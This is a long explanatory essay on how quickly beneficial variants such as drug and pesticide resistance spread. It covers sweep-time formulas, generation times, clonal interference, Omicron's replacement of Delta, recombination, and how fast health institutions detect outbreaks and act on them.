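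These numbers are probably somewhat too high, because the formula assumes that the variant grows smoothly from a single copy. Variants that start slowly tend to die out, so the survivors are mostly those that happened to grow quickly at first. Fisher's version, 2 ln(*Ns*) / *s*, leaves out the periods when chance dominates. It gives 534 generations for Yudkowsky's first example, or roughly 600 with those periods added back.

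For most of a sweep, the variant is either very rare or nearly universal. With *s* = 0.1 and a billion individuals, the formula gives 414 generations. The variant spends about 161 of them below 1% of the population, then takes 46 to go from 1% to half and another 46 to reach 99%. The last 161 generations remove the few remaining non-carriers, which hardly matters to a patient or a farmer. People who first notice a variant at 1% therefore have only about a ninth of the sweep left before it is in the majority.

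### From generations to years

Population size has little effect on the length of a sweep because it appears only inside a logarithm. With a 10% advantage, a sweep takes 276 generations in a population of one million and 414 in a population of one billion. A thousand times as many individuals make the sweep only 50% longer, but they cut the wait for a successful mutant by a factor of a thousand. The choice between census size and effective size therefore also matters less for the sweep. The ICTS lecture slides *Joint Influence of Selection, Mutation, and Drift on Evolutionary Divergence* put twice the effective size in the logarithm instead of the census size. If the effective size were 100 times smaller than a census size of one billion, the sweep would take about 336 generations instead of 414.

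The time to spread is the number of generations multiplied by the generation time, so generation time can change it far more than population size can. At one day per generation, 414 generations take 1.1 years. They take 16 years at two weeks per generation and about 10,000 years at 25 years per generation.

This comparison assumes that the advantage per generation is the same in every species, but sometimes it is more natural to assume the same advantage per month. Suppose farmers spray a field once a month, and each spraying kills half of the susceptible insects but no resistant ones. The ratio of resistant to susceptible insects then doubles every month, whether the species breeds every two weeks or every four. Resistance that starts at one in a million reaches half the population after 20 months in both cases. Short generations still help the insects recover their numbers after each spraying,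 but they don't make resistance spread faster.

### Where the formula fails

The formula fails badly when selection is strong. Suppose a drug kills 99% of non-carriers each generation and doesn't harm carriers. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows a hundredfold each generation, so *s* = 99, and the formula gives an impossible 0.4 generations for a sweep through a billion bacteria. Replacing *s* with ln(1 + *s*) corrects the error and gives nine generations. For *s* = 0.1, the correction only changes the answer from 414 to 435 generations.

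Even nine generations would be a misleading answer, because the population collapses. A single resistant cell whose line doubled every generation would have only 32 descendants after five generations, though they would already be the majority. Reaching a billion from that one cell would take about 30 doublings. When a drug is this effective, the patient's outcome depends on how quickly the resistant bacteria can multiply.

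Most of the spider mite populations tested were highly resistant to cyetpyrafen within four years, probably because selection was strong. At the laboratory rate of about 11 days per generation, a variant with a 10% advantage would need around eight years to sweep through a population of one million.

Changes in population size also matter while the variant is rare. According to UBC's *Rates of Evolution*, beneficial mutations establish themselves more easily in a growing population, because individuals leave more offspring on average and a new mutation is less likely to be lost by chance. These mutations have more difficulty establishing themselves in a shrinking population. A pest spreading into new fields is therefore more dangerous in this respect than one whose numbers are falling.

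The formula gives an average, and Charlesworth (2019), in *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation*, calculated that individual sweeps can differ substantially from it even in very large populations. In species that carry two copies of each gene, whether a mutation has its full effect with one copy or only with two makes surprisingly little difference to the total time.

The formula also assumes that no other beneficial mutation is spreading at the same time, and that every individual competes equally with every other. The second assumption is wrong for bacteria on a surface or people in different cities.

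### Measured generation times

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, can divide every 20 minutes in the laboratory. At that rate, 414 generations take less than six days. But laboratory bacteria live in warm liquid with plenty of food and oxygen, while those in the gut have little oxygen and are probably close to starvation much of the time.

It is hard to watch bacteria divide inside an animal, so Gibson, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild*, used mutation rates to estimate how often they divide. *E. coli* accumulates about 1.44 × 10⁻⁷ mutations per DNA base per year in the wild, and about 2.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ per base per generation in the laboratory. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 570 generations a year, or one every 15 hours, which is 45 times slower than in the laboratory.

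The gap between generation times in the wild and in the laboratory varied greatly among the five species with both measurements. *Salmonella enterica* took 25 hours per generation in the wild and half an hour in the laboratory, while the cholera bacterium took 1.1 hours in the wild and 40 minutes in the laboratory. For *Staphylococcus aureus*, the species that infected the MRSA patient, the estimated generation time in the wild was 1.87 hours. At that rate, the bacteria in the patient's blood would have gone through about 17,400 generations in 1,356 days, compared with 32,500 if they had divided every hour.

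These estimates are rough. The standard error for *E. coli* is 7.7 hours, and Fisher puts its division time in the human gut at a few days. The method also assumes that bacteria mutate at the same rate per generation in the wild as in the laboratory. Gibson and colleagues think the rate is probably higher in the wild, because of stress and because some mutations occur when DNA isn't being copied. That would make real generations longer than they estimated. But natural selection removes some harmful mutations before anyone can count them, and the team calculates that this makes its doubling times about 37% too long.

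The method agrees with an independent estimate in one case. It gives a generation time of 2.3 hours for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and other researchers had estimated 1.9 to 2.4 hours for the species in a cystic fibrosis patient, based on the amount of protein-making machinery in its cells. The averages may still hide short bursts of rapid growth, which could matter a lot during an infection.

Doubling times measured in the laboratory do not reliably predict which species of bacteria evolve fastest. *Investigating Evolutionary Rate Variation in Bacteria* compared these times with the rate at which bacteria accumulate mutations in nature. Species that divided faster tended to accumulate mutations faster, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance, especially after the researchers accounted for how closely the species were related.

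For a virus, generation time can mean the time between rounds of copying within one person or the time between one person's infection and the infections they cause. The time between infections determines how a variant spreads through a country. *Estimating the generation time for SARS-CoV-2 transmission using United States household data* puts it at 3.5 days for Omicron, a variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, when an infected person doesn't run out of people to infect. Within households, where they do, it was 3.0 days.

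Other methods give quite different estimates. *Intrinsic generation time of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant* reports 6.8 days, based on about 9,000 Italian households. The generation time may also have changed as the virus evolved. *Assessing changes in incubation period, serial interval, and generation time* pooled earlier studies and found averages of 4.95 days for the original virus, 3.65 for the Delta variant and 2.99 for the first form of Omicron. Each average comes from only a few studies, and the difference between Delta and Omicron could be due to chance.

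The table below shows how long the 414-generation sweep would take in different organisms. The fruit-fly figure is based on the range Karasov and colleagues gave, 1,000 to 1,500 generations in about 50 years, and the human figure is a conventional round number.

| Organism | Generation time | Time for 414 generations |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in the laboratory | 20 minutes | 6 days |
| *E. coli* in the wild | 15 hours | 8.5 months |
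| Omicron, from person to person | 3.5 days | 4 years |
| Fruit fly | 12 to 18 days | 14 to 21 years |
| Human | 25 years | 10,000 years |

Omicron actually took over in weeks, because its advantage was far larger than 10%.

### Resistance on a giant antibiotic plate

Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, filmed *E. coli* as it evolved resistance. They built a dish measuring 120 by 60 centimetres and filled it with bands of jelly. The outermost bands had no antibiotic, and the bands further in contained trimethoprim at 3, then 30, 300 and 3,000 times the dose that normally stops the bacteria from growing. A softer layer on top let the bacteria swim.

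The bacteria filled the drug-free bands and stopped at the edge of the first dose. A few resistant mutants then crossed it, and their descendants spread until a higher dose stopped them. This happened at each edge, and after ten days bacteria had spread over the strongest band. Bacteria sampled there could withstand about 10,000 times as much trimethoprim as the original strain. With another antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, this took 12 days and resistance rose about 100,000-fold. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* describes a later experiment in which bacteria reached the highest dose of ampicillin within nine days.

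Even if the bacteria had divided every 20 minutes, they would have gone through only 720 generations in ten days. Four successive sweeps with a 10% advantage in a population of a billion would need about 1,660 generations. The bacteria were faster because each new dose completely stopped the competitors of any mutant that could cross the edge, so the mutant had fresh food to itself.

When Baym and colleagues put the highest dose right next to the drug-free band, the bacteria never spread into the high-dose band. Some partly resistant mutants appeared where the drug had diffused and weakened, but they didn't advance. Adding a band with a moderate dose between the two made adaptation possible, because partly resistant mutants could multiply there and give rise to more resistant ones, though the band helped less if its dose was too high.

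Extra mutations did not noticeably speed up the bacteria's spread. In the trimethoprim experiments, at least six lineages independently acquired a defect in the gene that corrects copying errors, which greatly increased their mutation rate. These lineages reached the highest dose at roughly the same time as the others. This suggests that the supply of mutations wasn't the main limit on such a large plate. The researchers think the time needed to swim from one band to the next slowed the bacteria down.

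### Omicron's replacement of Delta in England

England had unusually good data on the spread of Omicron because researchers regularly tested random samples of the population. Random sampling avoids a bias in ordinary case counts, which depend on who decides to get tested. *Dynamics of competing SARS-CoV-2 variants during the Omicron epidemic in England* (Eales, de Oliveira Martins and colleagues, 2022) draws on these surveys and on genetic sequences of the virus from positive swabs.

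The first confirmed Omicron case in England came from a sample taken on 16 November 2021. By 7 December, about 0.11% of people in England had Omicron and 1.31% had Delta, so Omicron caused roughly 8% of infections. Its share reached 50% on 14 December and 90% on 23 December, long before anyone could have developed a vaccine matched to the variant.

The ratio of Omicron to Delta infections grew by an average of about 0.21 a day on a logarithmic scale, so it doubled every 3.3 days. With a generation time of 3.5 days, the ratio slightly more than doubled each generation, and *s* was about 1. With the Italian estimate of 6.8 days, *s* would be above 3. Omicron replaced Delta in the same number of days either way, because the researchers measured the growth per day directly.

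The date on which Omicron reached 90% is less certain than it looks, because the survey collected no samples between 14 December and 5 January and the researchers had to estimate the date with their model. *The rapid replacement of the Delta variant by Omicron (B.1.1.529) in England* (Paton, Overton and Ward, 2022) used daily data from ordinary tests in that period. Omicron could be identified because a common test that looks for three of the virus's genes failed to detect one of them in Omicron. The paper estimated that Omicron made up about 98% of cases by 1 January, which fits the survey well.

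Denmark, which also sequenced many samples, saw a similar replacement. According to *Molecular epidemiology of the SARS-CoV-2 variant Omicron BA.2 sub-lineage in Denmark*, the first form of Omicron, BA.1, rose from 2.8% of sequenced samples to 71.9% in three weeks. Laboratories prioritized suspected Omicron samples for part of that time, which may have exaggerated the rise. By early February, BA.1 had fallen to 7% because a second form of Omicron, BA.2, had already replaced it.

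### How distance and contact slow spread

In a well-mixed population, doubling the number of individuals adds only 14 generations to the sweep of a variant with a 10% advantage. On a surface, a variant can spread only from its edges. Its front advances at a roughly steady speed, so doubling the distance it must cover doubles the time.

Distance can also keep the best variants from spreading. Baym and colleagues found many mutants behind the advancing front that were more resistant than the bacteria leading it. These mutants could not spread because less resistant bacteria surrounded them and had used up the food. When the researchers moved some of the mutants ahead of the front, they grew in doses that stopped the leaders. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, reports that 40 to 80% of microbes live in densely packed groups, so this could be common outside the laboratory.

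Travel makes distance much less of an obstacle for a human virus. There were confirmed Omicron cases in 171 places by 20 January 2022, less than two months after scientists first classified it, even though many governments had banned travel. But *Tobler's law and wavefront patterns in the spatial spread of COVID-19* notes that Omicron began replacing Delta at different times in different European countries, most of which sequenced too few samples to track this precisely.

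Paton and colleagues estimate that Omicron caused 78% of cases in London on 14 December but only 23% in North East England. At that month's growth rates, the North East was about one to two weeks behind. Eales and colleagues found that infections multiplied at similar rates in every region and suggest that Omicron reached London earlier. Distance seems to have delayed the start of each local sweep without slowing its growth.

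Contact between people affects the sweep itself. Paton and colleagues found that the rate at which Omicron replaced Delta fell by about half between 14 and 15 December. This happened in all regions at about the same time, although Omicron was much more common in some than in others, so competition between the variants is an unlikely explanation. The researchers think people may have changed their behaviour in response to public health messages or new rules, in a way that affected Omicron more than Delta, but they can't establish the cause from their data. By 20 December, Omicron's share in the North East was about 21 percentage points lower than it would have been without the slowdown.

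Eales and colleagues instead describe a gradual decline in Omicron's advantage, from 0.37 a day on 3 December to 0.11 on 8 January. They suggest this may be because Omicron spread first among younger, more sociable people, or because it has a shorter generation time. Their surveys stopped on 14 December, just as the sudden drop would have occurred, and their model smooths over gaps, so it could easily have missed such a drop.

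A pathogen can adapt quickly within a patient and still spread slowly between patients, because spread depends on contact. A resistant bacterium that divides every two hours may take over one person's infection within days, but it needs a cough, a shared surface or a nurse's unwashed hands to reach the next person. If that happens once a month, the relevant generation time for the hospital as a whole is a month.

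## Why larger populations bring diminishing returns

The sweeps described so far occurred one at a time. In a large population, other beneficial mutations usually arise before the first has finished spreading. In organisms that reproduce by copying themselves, such as bacteria, these mutations compete and most disappear. A population a thousand times larger may therefore accumulate improvements only about twice as fast.

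### Two lineages in competition

Biologists call this competition *clonal interference*. Suppose 100 million bacteria live in a well-mixed flask. Mutation A raises a cell's growth rate by 5% per generation, and mutation B raises it by 10%.

1. A arises in one cell, survives the early period when luck matters most, and spreads until a million cells carry it, or 1% of the population.
2. B arises in a cell without A and reaches ten copies, enough to be reasonably secure.
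3. B is still too rare to have any effect, so A keeps spreading. After another 160 generations, about 94% of the bacteria carry A and 3% carry B.
4. B carriers have been growing faster than A carriers all along. The two are equally common after 230 generations, and after about 320 generations B carriers make up 99% of the population.
5. A dies out.

A cell with both mutations would have had a 15% advantage and outcompeted every other cell in the flask. But a bacterium inherits its DNA from a single parent, so A and B can occur together only if one of them arises in a cell that already carries the other. Once A has died out, cells carrying B can gain it only if the mutation happens again.

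A could still have won with the help of a third mutation, C, as Fogle, Nagle and Desai (2008) describe in *Clonal Interference, Multiple Mutations, and Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations*. If C adds 7% and occurs in a cell with A, that cell's descendants have a 12% advantage and outcompete B. Whether a mutation spreads therefore depends on which cell it occurs in as well as on its own advantage.

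The geneticists Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller pointed out the problem in the early 1930s. Some later researchers use "clonal interference" only when a stronger mutation displaces a weaker one, and treat competition between combinations of mutations separately. Here the term covers both, because they usually occur together.

### When mutations begin to collide

Let *U* be the rate per generation at which an individual acquires beneficial mutations of any kind, whereas *u* is the rate of one specific mutation. A population of *N* individuals then produces *N* × *U* beneficial mutations per generation. For simplicity, suppose they all give the same advantage *s*.

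Desai and Fisher, in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, work out how quickly such a population adapts. (This is Daniel Fisher, whose estimates of survival chances and sweep times were cited earlier.) They measure the speed of adaptation, *v*, as how much the population's average growth rate increases each generation.

If beneficial mutations are rare, each one sweeps before the next establishes itself. In Desai and Fisher's model a new mutation survives with probability *s*, so *N* × *U* × *s* mutations establish themselves per generation. Each adds *s* to the growth rate, which gives

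*v* = *NUs*²

In this regime, doubling the population doubles the speed.

This stops being true when sweeps start to overlap. A mutation needs about ln(*Ns*)/*s* generations to take over most of the population, and a new one establishes itself every 1/(*NUs*) generations. The two times are equal when

*N* × *U* × ln(*Ns*) = 1

With *s* = 0.01 and *U* = 10⁻⁵, the two times are equal at a population of about 19,000, which is tiny for bacteria. Desai and Fisher also give a formula for the transition between the two regimes, *v* ≈ *s*² / (ln(*Ns*) + 1/(*NU*)). By this formula, interference has already halved the speed when the two times are equal.

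For much larger populations, their approximation is

*v* ≈ *s*² × [2 ln(*Ns*) − ln(*s*/*U*)] / ln²(*s*/*U*)

The formula includes the factor *s*² because a mutation with a larger advantage both adds more to the growth rate and spreads faster. The term ln(*Ns*) reflects how long a newly established lineage takes to grow into the majority, and it is the only term that contains population size. The term ln(*s*/*U*) reflects how long the fittest lineage takes to gain its next beneficial mutation. It increases as mutations get rarer, and the formula divides by its square, so rarer mutations slow adaptation.

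For a million individuals, with the same *s* and *U*, ln(*Ns*) is 9.2 and ln(*s*/*U*) is 6.9, so *v* is about 0.000024. For a billion, ln(*Ns*) rises to 16.1 and *v* to about 0.000053. A population a thousand times larger therefore adapts only 2.2 times faster. Each further tenfold increase in population adds the same amount to the speed, about 0.00001.

It may be easier to picture these speeds as the number of generations the average individual takes to gain one more beneficial mutation:

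| Population size | If sweeps never interfered | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,200 |
| 19,000 | 530 | 1,050 |
| 1 million | 10 | 410 |
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 190 |
| 1 trillion | 0.00001 | 120 |

Papers on this subject use conventions that differ by factors of about two. Besides the survival chances of *s* and 2*s* used earlier, some use about 2.8*s* for cells that divide in two. When mutations sweep one at a time, the speed of adaptation is proportional to this chance. In the crowded regime, the chance appears only inside logarithms, so the choice hardly matters. Papers also disagree about when a sweep is over. In *The Speed of Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations*, Wilke counts the whole time until the last non-carriers are gone. This roughly doubles the sweep time and puts the start of the crowded regime at about 5,800 individuals in this example instead of 19,000.

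### Why most beneficial mutations go to waste

In a population of a billion with these values, 10,000 beneficial mutations occur every generation, and about 100 of them would become established if they had no competition. That adds up to nearly 19,000 potential sweeps over the 190 generations that the average individual takes to gain one mutation, but only a handful of those mutations contribute to the eventual gain.

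Most of the bacteria carry close to the average number of beneficial mutations, and a few carry several more. The descendants of those few will eventually replace all the others. A new beneficial mutation in an average cell adds only one to its total, so its descendants will still lose to bacteria that carry more. Almost all mutations occur in such cells, because almost all cells are close to average.

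Desai and Fisher derive the speed of adaptation by treating the fittest bacteria, called the front, and the average separately. If the front is *q* mutations ahead of the average, its advantage is *q* × *s*.

1. **The front moves** when one of the fittest bacteria acquires another mutation. Their lineage is small at first but grows quickly, and it produces a successful new mutant after about ln(*s*/*U*)/(*qs*) generations. Each new mutant moves the front forward by *s*, so the front's speed is about *qs*²/ln(*s*/*U*).
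2. **The average moves** as the fittest lineage takes over. Its advantage shrinks from *qs* to nothing as the rest of the population catches up, so on average it is about half of *qs*. The takeover therefore lasts about 2 ln(*Ns*)/(*qs*) generations and raises average fitness by *qs*. This gives a speed of about (*qs*)²/(2 ln(*Ns*)).
3. **The two speeds have to match** in the long run. If the front moved faster than the average, the lead would grow, and a larger lead speeds up the average more than it speeds up the front. The lead therefore settles at about *q* = 2 ln(*Ns*)/ln(*s*/*U*).

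Putting this value of *q* into the formula for either speed gives 2*s*² ln(*Ns*)/ln²(*s*/*U*), a rougher version of the formula above. In the worked example, the fittest bacteria are about 2.7 mutations ahead of the average in a population of a million and 4.7 ahead in a population of a billion.

A larger population speeds up adaptation only because the leading lineages take longer to become the majority, which gives them time to get further ahead. It doesn't directly put more bacteria at the front, since each new leading lineage starts from a few dozen cells whatever the population size.

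A higher mutation rate acts directly on the front. In the population of a million, raising *U* tenfold makes adaptation 2.7 times faster, a larger gain than a thousandfold increase in population size gives. But most mutations are harmful, and a higher mutation rate produces more of those too. In Wilke's simulations, populations of 10,000 and 100,000 became less fit over time when each genome acquired an average of 0.4 mutations per generation and only one mutation in 10,000 was beneficial.

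Estimates of *U* differ so much that it's hard to say exactly how large a real population has to be before interference sets in. Wilke cites two for *E. coli*, 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, which put the threshold at about 47 million and 2 million bacteria. *Genetic draft, selective interference, and population genetics of rapid adaptation* (Neher, 2013) reports a later estimate of about 10⁻⁵, with an average advantage of about 1%, the same values as in the worked example. According to *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (Park, Simon and Krug, 2009), such estimates depend strongly on what researchers assume about how many mutations have large effects. An infection with a billion bacteria would be above the threshold on any of these figures.

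### Experiments on population size

In 1999, Arjan de Visser and colleagues tested whether adaptation speeds up in proportion to the supply of mutations. They grew *E. coli* at two population sizes and three mutation rates, each covering roughly a hundredfold range, and measured how much fitter the bacteria became over 1,000 generations. According to Wilke, the speed of adaptation did not rise in proportion to either population size or mutation rate, and it changed very little except at the lowest mutation rate.

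The results support clonal interference in general, but the speed of adaptation seemed to reach a maximum, whereas the theory predicts that it should keep rising slowly. Wilke suggests two reasons. The experimenters plotted speed against population size multiplied by mutation rate, but the two affect speed differently, so their product alone can't predict it. The large populations also slowed down after about 500 generations, perhaps because they had already found most of the available improvements. In the first 200 generations, which fit the theory better, the mutation rate had a strong effect in small populations and a weak one in large ones.

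A similar experiment by Miralles and colleagues used vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. A curve that levels off fit their data better than a straight line, but Wilke thinks a logarithmic curve might fit just as well, since the measured speeds never reached a plateau. The larger populations also had more viruses per cell, so viruses may have slowed each other down by interfering inside cells, an effect separate from competition between mutations.

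Neher describes an experiment in which Hegreness and colleagues used fluorescent markers to observe competing lineages of *E. coli* directly. Desai, Fisher, Andrew Murray and other groups found that beneficial mutations in yeast arise readily and compete with each other. At any moment, a yeast population contains many lineages that differ in fitness, and the fate of a new mutation depends mainly on which lineage it occurs in. Fogle and colleagues, citing the yeast researchers, write that large populations often contain cells with three or four beneficial mutations that have not yet spread through the whole population.

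Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli* are well inside the crowded regime. Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, puts their average size over the daily transfers at 33 million and *U* at about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. At these values, a sweep takes about 2,000 times as long as the interval between successful mutations. A genetic analysis of the first 60,000 generations found extensive clonal interference.

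The formulas above assume that new mutations keep giving the same advantage, which would make fitness rise at a steady rate. But Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported in 2013 that the bacteria in Lenski's populations were gaining fitness more and more slowly. The usual explanation, according to Krug, is that later mutations bring smaller advantages.

Returns can also diminish because a population has already improved, which could happen at any population size. *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness* describes this effect in thousands of yeast strains, each missing one gene, as they adapted to the poison arsenite. The less fit strains adapted much faster, and a strain's initial fitness explained nearly all of the inherited differences in speed. An experimenter who sees adaptation level off therefore has to work out whether mutations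 are competing or the easy improvements are running out.

### Mutations with large effects

Real mutations differ in how much advantage they give, and a larger population is more likely to contain a very beneficial one. In Wilke's model, small advantages are common and larger ones are progressively rarer. As the population grows, the rate at which mutations spread to everyone approaches a limit equal to the average advantage of new mutations. If that average is 1%, the limit is one mutation every 100 generations. But the mutations that spread have larger effects in larger populations, so fitness still rises faster as the population grows.

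In simulations, Fogle and colleagues found that when strong mutations are common enough, they almost always win once established, but when they are very rare, lineages that combine several modest mutations can outcompete them. Influenza seems to fall in between. Neher reports that the virus's global population acquires several useful mutations a year, and that a strain usually becomes dominant through a few mutations rather than one.

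Drug resistance mutations are often strongly beneficial during treatment. In the example with a billion bacteria, the fittest cells have an advantage of about 5% over the average. A mutation that doubles a cell's growth relative to its neighbours during treatment easily outweighs that advantage, whichever cell it occurs in. Clonal interference therefore does very little to delay resistance that needs one strongly beneficial mutation, and the wait for such a mutation still halves when the population doubles. Interference matters more when adaptation requires many small improvements, such as those that restore growth lost to a resistance mutation.

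### Whether there is a maximum speed

Population geneticists have argued since the 1960s about whether adaptation without sex has a maximum speed. Park and colleagues trace the dispute to James Crow and Motoo Kimura, who calculated in 1965 that the speed levels off in very large asexual populations but keeps rising in proportion to population size in sexual ones. John Maynard Smith objected that sex makes no difference in an infinite population, at least in a model with two possible mutations, because every combination already exists. Both results turned out to be useful because real populations can be very large but still far from infinite.

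Wilke concluded in 2004 that the speed of adaptation has no hard limit as population size grows, as long as stronger mutations remain available. The speed rises with the logarithm of population size, and eventually with the logarithm of that logarithm, which grows even more slowly. He expected a limit if large-effect mutations did not exist.

Yu, Etheridge and Cuthbertson (2010), in *Asymptotic Behavior of the Rate of Adaptation*, proved this expectation wrong in at least one important case. In their model, all beneficial mutations have the same effect, so there are no large ones to find. Most mutations can be harmful, as long as a fixed proportion is beneficial. They showed that the speed of adaptation still grows without limit as *N* increases, at least about as fast as ln *N* raised to any power below one. In their simulations, it rose roughly in line with ln *N* even when only 0.2% of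 mutations were beneficial.

The disagreement comes from what the two models include. Wilke's calculation treats each mutation as a separate competitor and leaves out lineages that accumulate several. In Yu and colleagues' model, a larger population lets the fittest individuals get further ahead by accumulating more mutations, even though each has a small effect. The proof seems decisive for populations that fit its assumptions. The two papers agree on the main question, however, and Yu and colleagues list Wilke among those who had argued against a limit. They cite work by Nick Barton and Jonathan Coe as suggesting that there is one.

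The dispute makes little practical difference for any population that could exist. By Desai and Fisher's formula, with the values used above, even 10³⁰ individuals would adapt only about 11 times faster than a million. Neher points out that experiments can hardly distinguish a true limit from a speed that is still rising this slowly. The models also assume that beneficial mutations never run out, but in Lenski's flasks the improvements have already become smaller.

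Adaptation may have a real speed limit when organisms live on a surface, as in a bacterial mat. A variant there can spread only from its edges, so its sweep takes longer, and more mutations arise elsewhere in the meantime and compete with it. Krug reports that in a model of this kind, the speed reaches a maximum that does not depend on population size. In two dimensions, the maximum is proportional to *s*² multiplied by the cube root of *U*. Beyond a certain size, a larger mat has more regions adapting side by side, but they don't adapt any faster.

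### Combining improvements through sex and gene transfer

All of this waste occurs because, without sex, A and B can get into the same cell only by a second mutation. If a parent with A mates with a parent with B, some of their offspring can inherit both through *recombination*, the mixing of DNA from different individuals. Neither mutation then has to die out for the other to spread.

The idea that sex speeds up adaptation in this way is called the Fisher-Muller hypothesis. *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations* (2011) argues that this benefit probably outweighs other proposed advantages of sex in most populations, especially microbial ones, because they are nearly always under selection. Recombination also separates useful mutations from harmful ones. Without it, a useful mutation that occurs in a cell with several harmful ones carries them along as it spreads.

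Krug reports that even a low rate of recombination greatly increases the speed of adaptation in theoretical models. Desai and Fisher suggest that when recombination is uncommon, its average effect can be misleading, because adaptation depends on whether it occasionally produces an individual much fitter than the rest. That individual's descendants can then take over by ordinary copying.

Many pathogens recombine. HIV and influenza viruses mostly copy themselves, but two variants that infect the same cell can exchange genetic material. This could help HIV evolve resistance to a combination of drugs, because a virus that resists one drug can acquire resistance to a second from another virus. Recombination doesn't always help, since it can also separate resistance mutations that a virus already carries together.

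Bacteria can take up DNA from their neighbours, often as small rings called plasmids. A plasmid may carry a complete resistance gene that evolved in another species. A bacterium that receives it can gain resistance without waiting for the mutations to arise and compete with one another. AI agents that share what they find could combine improvements in a similar way.

Sexual populations don't escape interference completely. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so a good mutation may still be stuck for many generations with poor neighbours. Even when genes are far apart, a mutation spends each generation in an individual whose other genes affect how many offspring it leaves. Barton (1995), in *Linkage and the Limits to Natural Selection*, finds that when genes are not tightly linked, this reduces effective population size by a factor of

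*N*/*N*ₑ = 1 + var(*W*) / (2*r*²)

Here var(*W*) is the inherited variance in fitness, and *r* is the probability that recombination separates the two genes in one generation. For genes on different chromosomes, *r* is 0.5, so if var(*W*) is 0.1, the factor is 1.2 and a beneficial mutation loses about a sixth of its chance of spreading. If *r* is 0.2 instead, the factor is 2.25 and the mutation loses more than half of its chance.

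Apart from the direct effect of new mutations, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the inherited variance in fitness. A sexual population that adapts faster must therefore have more variance, which lowers the chance that any particular mutation spreads. Doubling the supply of mutations should then less than double the speed of adaptation, although the loss is small when variance is low and recombination is frequent.

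Yeast can reproduce with or without sex, so researchers can use it to study how recombination affects adaptation. *Embracing Complexity*, a review of such experiments, concludes that sexual reproduction makes adaptation more efficient and that selection acts on standing variation before it acts on new mutations. A large and varied sexual population can therefore adapt by recombining the genetic variants it already has.

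## How fast human institutions respond to evolving threats

Health authorities often detect an outbreak within a week, but adapting a vaccine has taken most of a year, and a new antibiotic or pesticide takes more than a decade. Many pathogens and pests adapt faster than people can develop these countermeasures. Some of them still remain under control, so slow adaptation can't be the only reason blind optimizers are manageable.

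### Detection

The 7-1-7 target is a public health standard for the early part of response time. It gives a country seven days from the first case to detect an outbreak, one more day to notify public health authorities, and another seven to complete its early response, for a total of 15 days (Global Health NOW, 2026). The early response includes sending investigators, confirming the disease in a laboratory and starting treatment or vaccination. Institutions including the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank have adopted the target.

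Countries met the full 7-1-7 target in about 37% of the 593 outbreaks covered by the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* (2026). They met it in 23% of the 109 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases and 40% of the 484 other outbreaks.

Officials can be slow to use a vaccine even when it has already been developed. Authorities detected 73% of vaccine-preventable outbreaks on time and reported 78% on time, but they completed the early response on time in only 39%, compared with 60% for other outbreaks. Most of the delay was in starting the response and getting laboratory results.

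Thailand detects and responds to outbreaks faster than most countries. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events there between January 2024 and mid-2025. The median times were less than a day to detect an event, less than a day to report it and two days to respond. For dangerous or newly emerging diseases, the median was five days for detection and one day for response. Half of the events with complete records met the full 7-1-7 target, but more than 40% of events lacked complete records, which may make the results look better than they were.

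Medians also hide the longest delays, which can do the most damage. According to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, authorities in Liberia took a median of six days to detect outbreaks, but 69 days to detect one of them. An outbreak that doubles every week grows more than 900-fold in 69 days. Faster laboratories would only partly help, because the most widespread cause of delay is that patients wait before seeking care, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026), which draws on 1,680 outbreaks.

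All these figures measure how soon people notice an outbreak. Noticing that a known pathogen or pest has changed is a separate problem, because somebody has to sequence it or test it against the drug or pesticide, and they may test in the wrong place. For example, farmers in Asia began spraying diamides, a new family of insecticides, in 2006 and 2007 against the diamondback moth, whose caterpillars eat cabbages and related crops. According to *Rapid selection for resistance to diamide insecticides in Plutella xylostella* (Troczka, Williamson and colleagues, 2017), the manufacturer DuPont tested moths in the Philippine provinces of Benguet and Laguna from 2006 to 2008 and found them highly susceptible. Reports that diamides were failing came in September 2009 from another province, Cebu.

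### Decision

A doctor who learns that an infection resists one drug can prescribe another the same day, but international bodies often make decisions on a fixed schedule. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) explains that it consults experts every February to choose the strains for the next northern hemisphere vaccine and every September for the southern one. WHO has to choose early because manufacturers need about six months to make the doses.

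Subclade K, a variant of H3N2 influenza, spread around the world before a vaccine matched to it was available. It emerged in August 2025, according to ReachMD's summary of WHO surveillance. On 26 September, WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025) named an H3N2 strain from 2024 for the southern winter of 2026. One month was probably too little time to tell that the new variant would matter. The variant became predominant and brought an early flu season to several countries. On 27 February 2026, WHO changed the H3N2 strain in the northern vaccine to match it. That vaccine was due in clinics in the autumn, about 13 months after the variant emerged and after the season it had dominated.

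A quick decision can also be wrong if nobody knows where a variant came from. Hawkins, Bass and colleagues (2018) point out in *The evolutionary origins of pesticide resistance* that quarantine may keep a resistance mutation from spreading if it arose in one place. If the mutation is already present at low frequency wherever the pest lives, quarantine achieves little, and farmers in each region have to change how they use the pesticide.

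### Development

On 11 January 2020, researchers released the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19. Moderna, an American company, settled on the design of its vaccine two days later and gave the first dose to a volunteer in March. Britain's regulator authorized a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence appeared. No vaccine against a new disease had been developed so quickly before. The design took days, and testing and manufacturing took most of the year.

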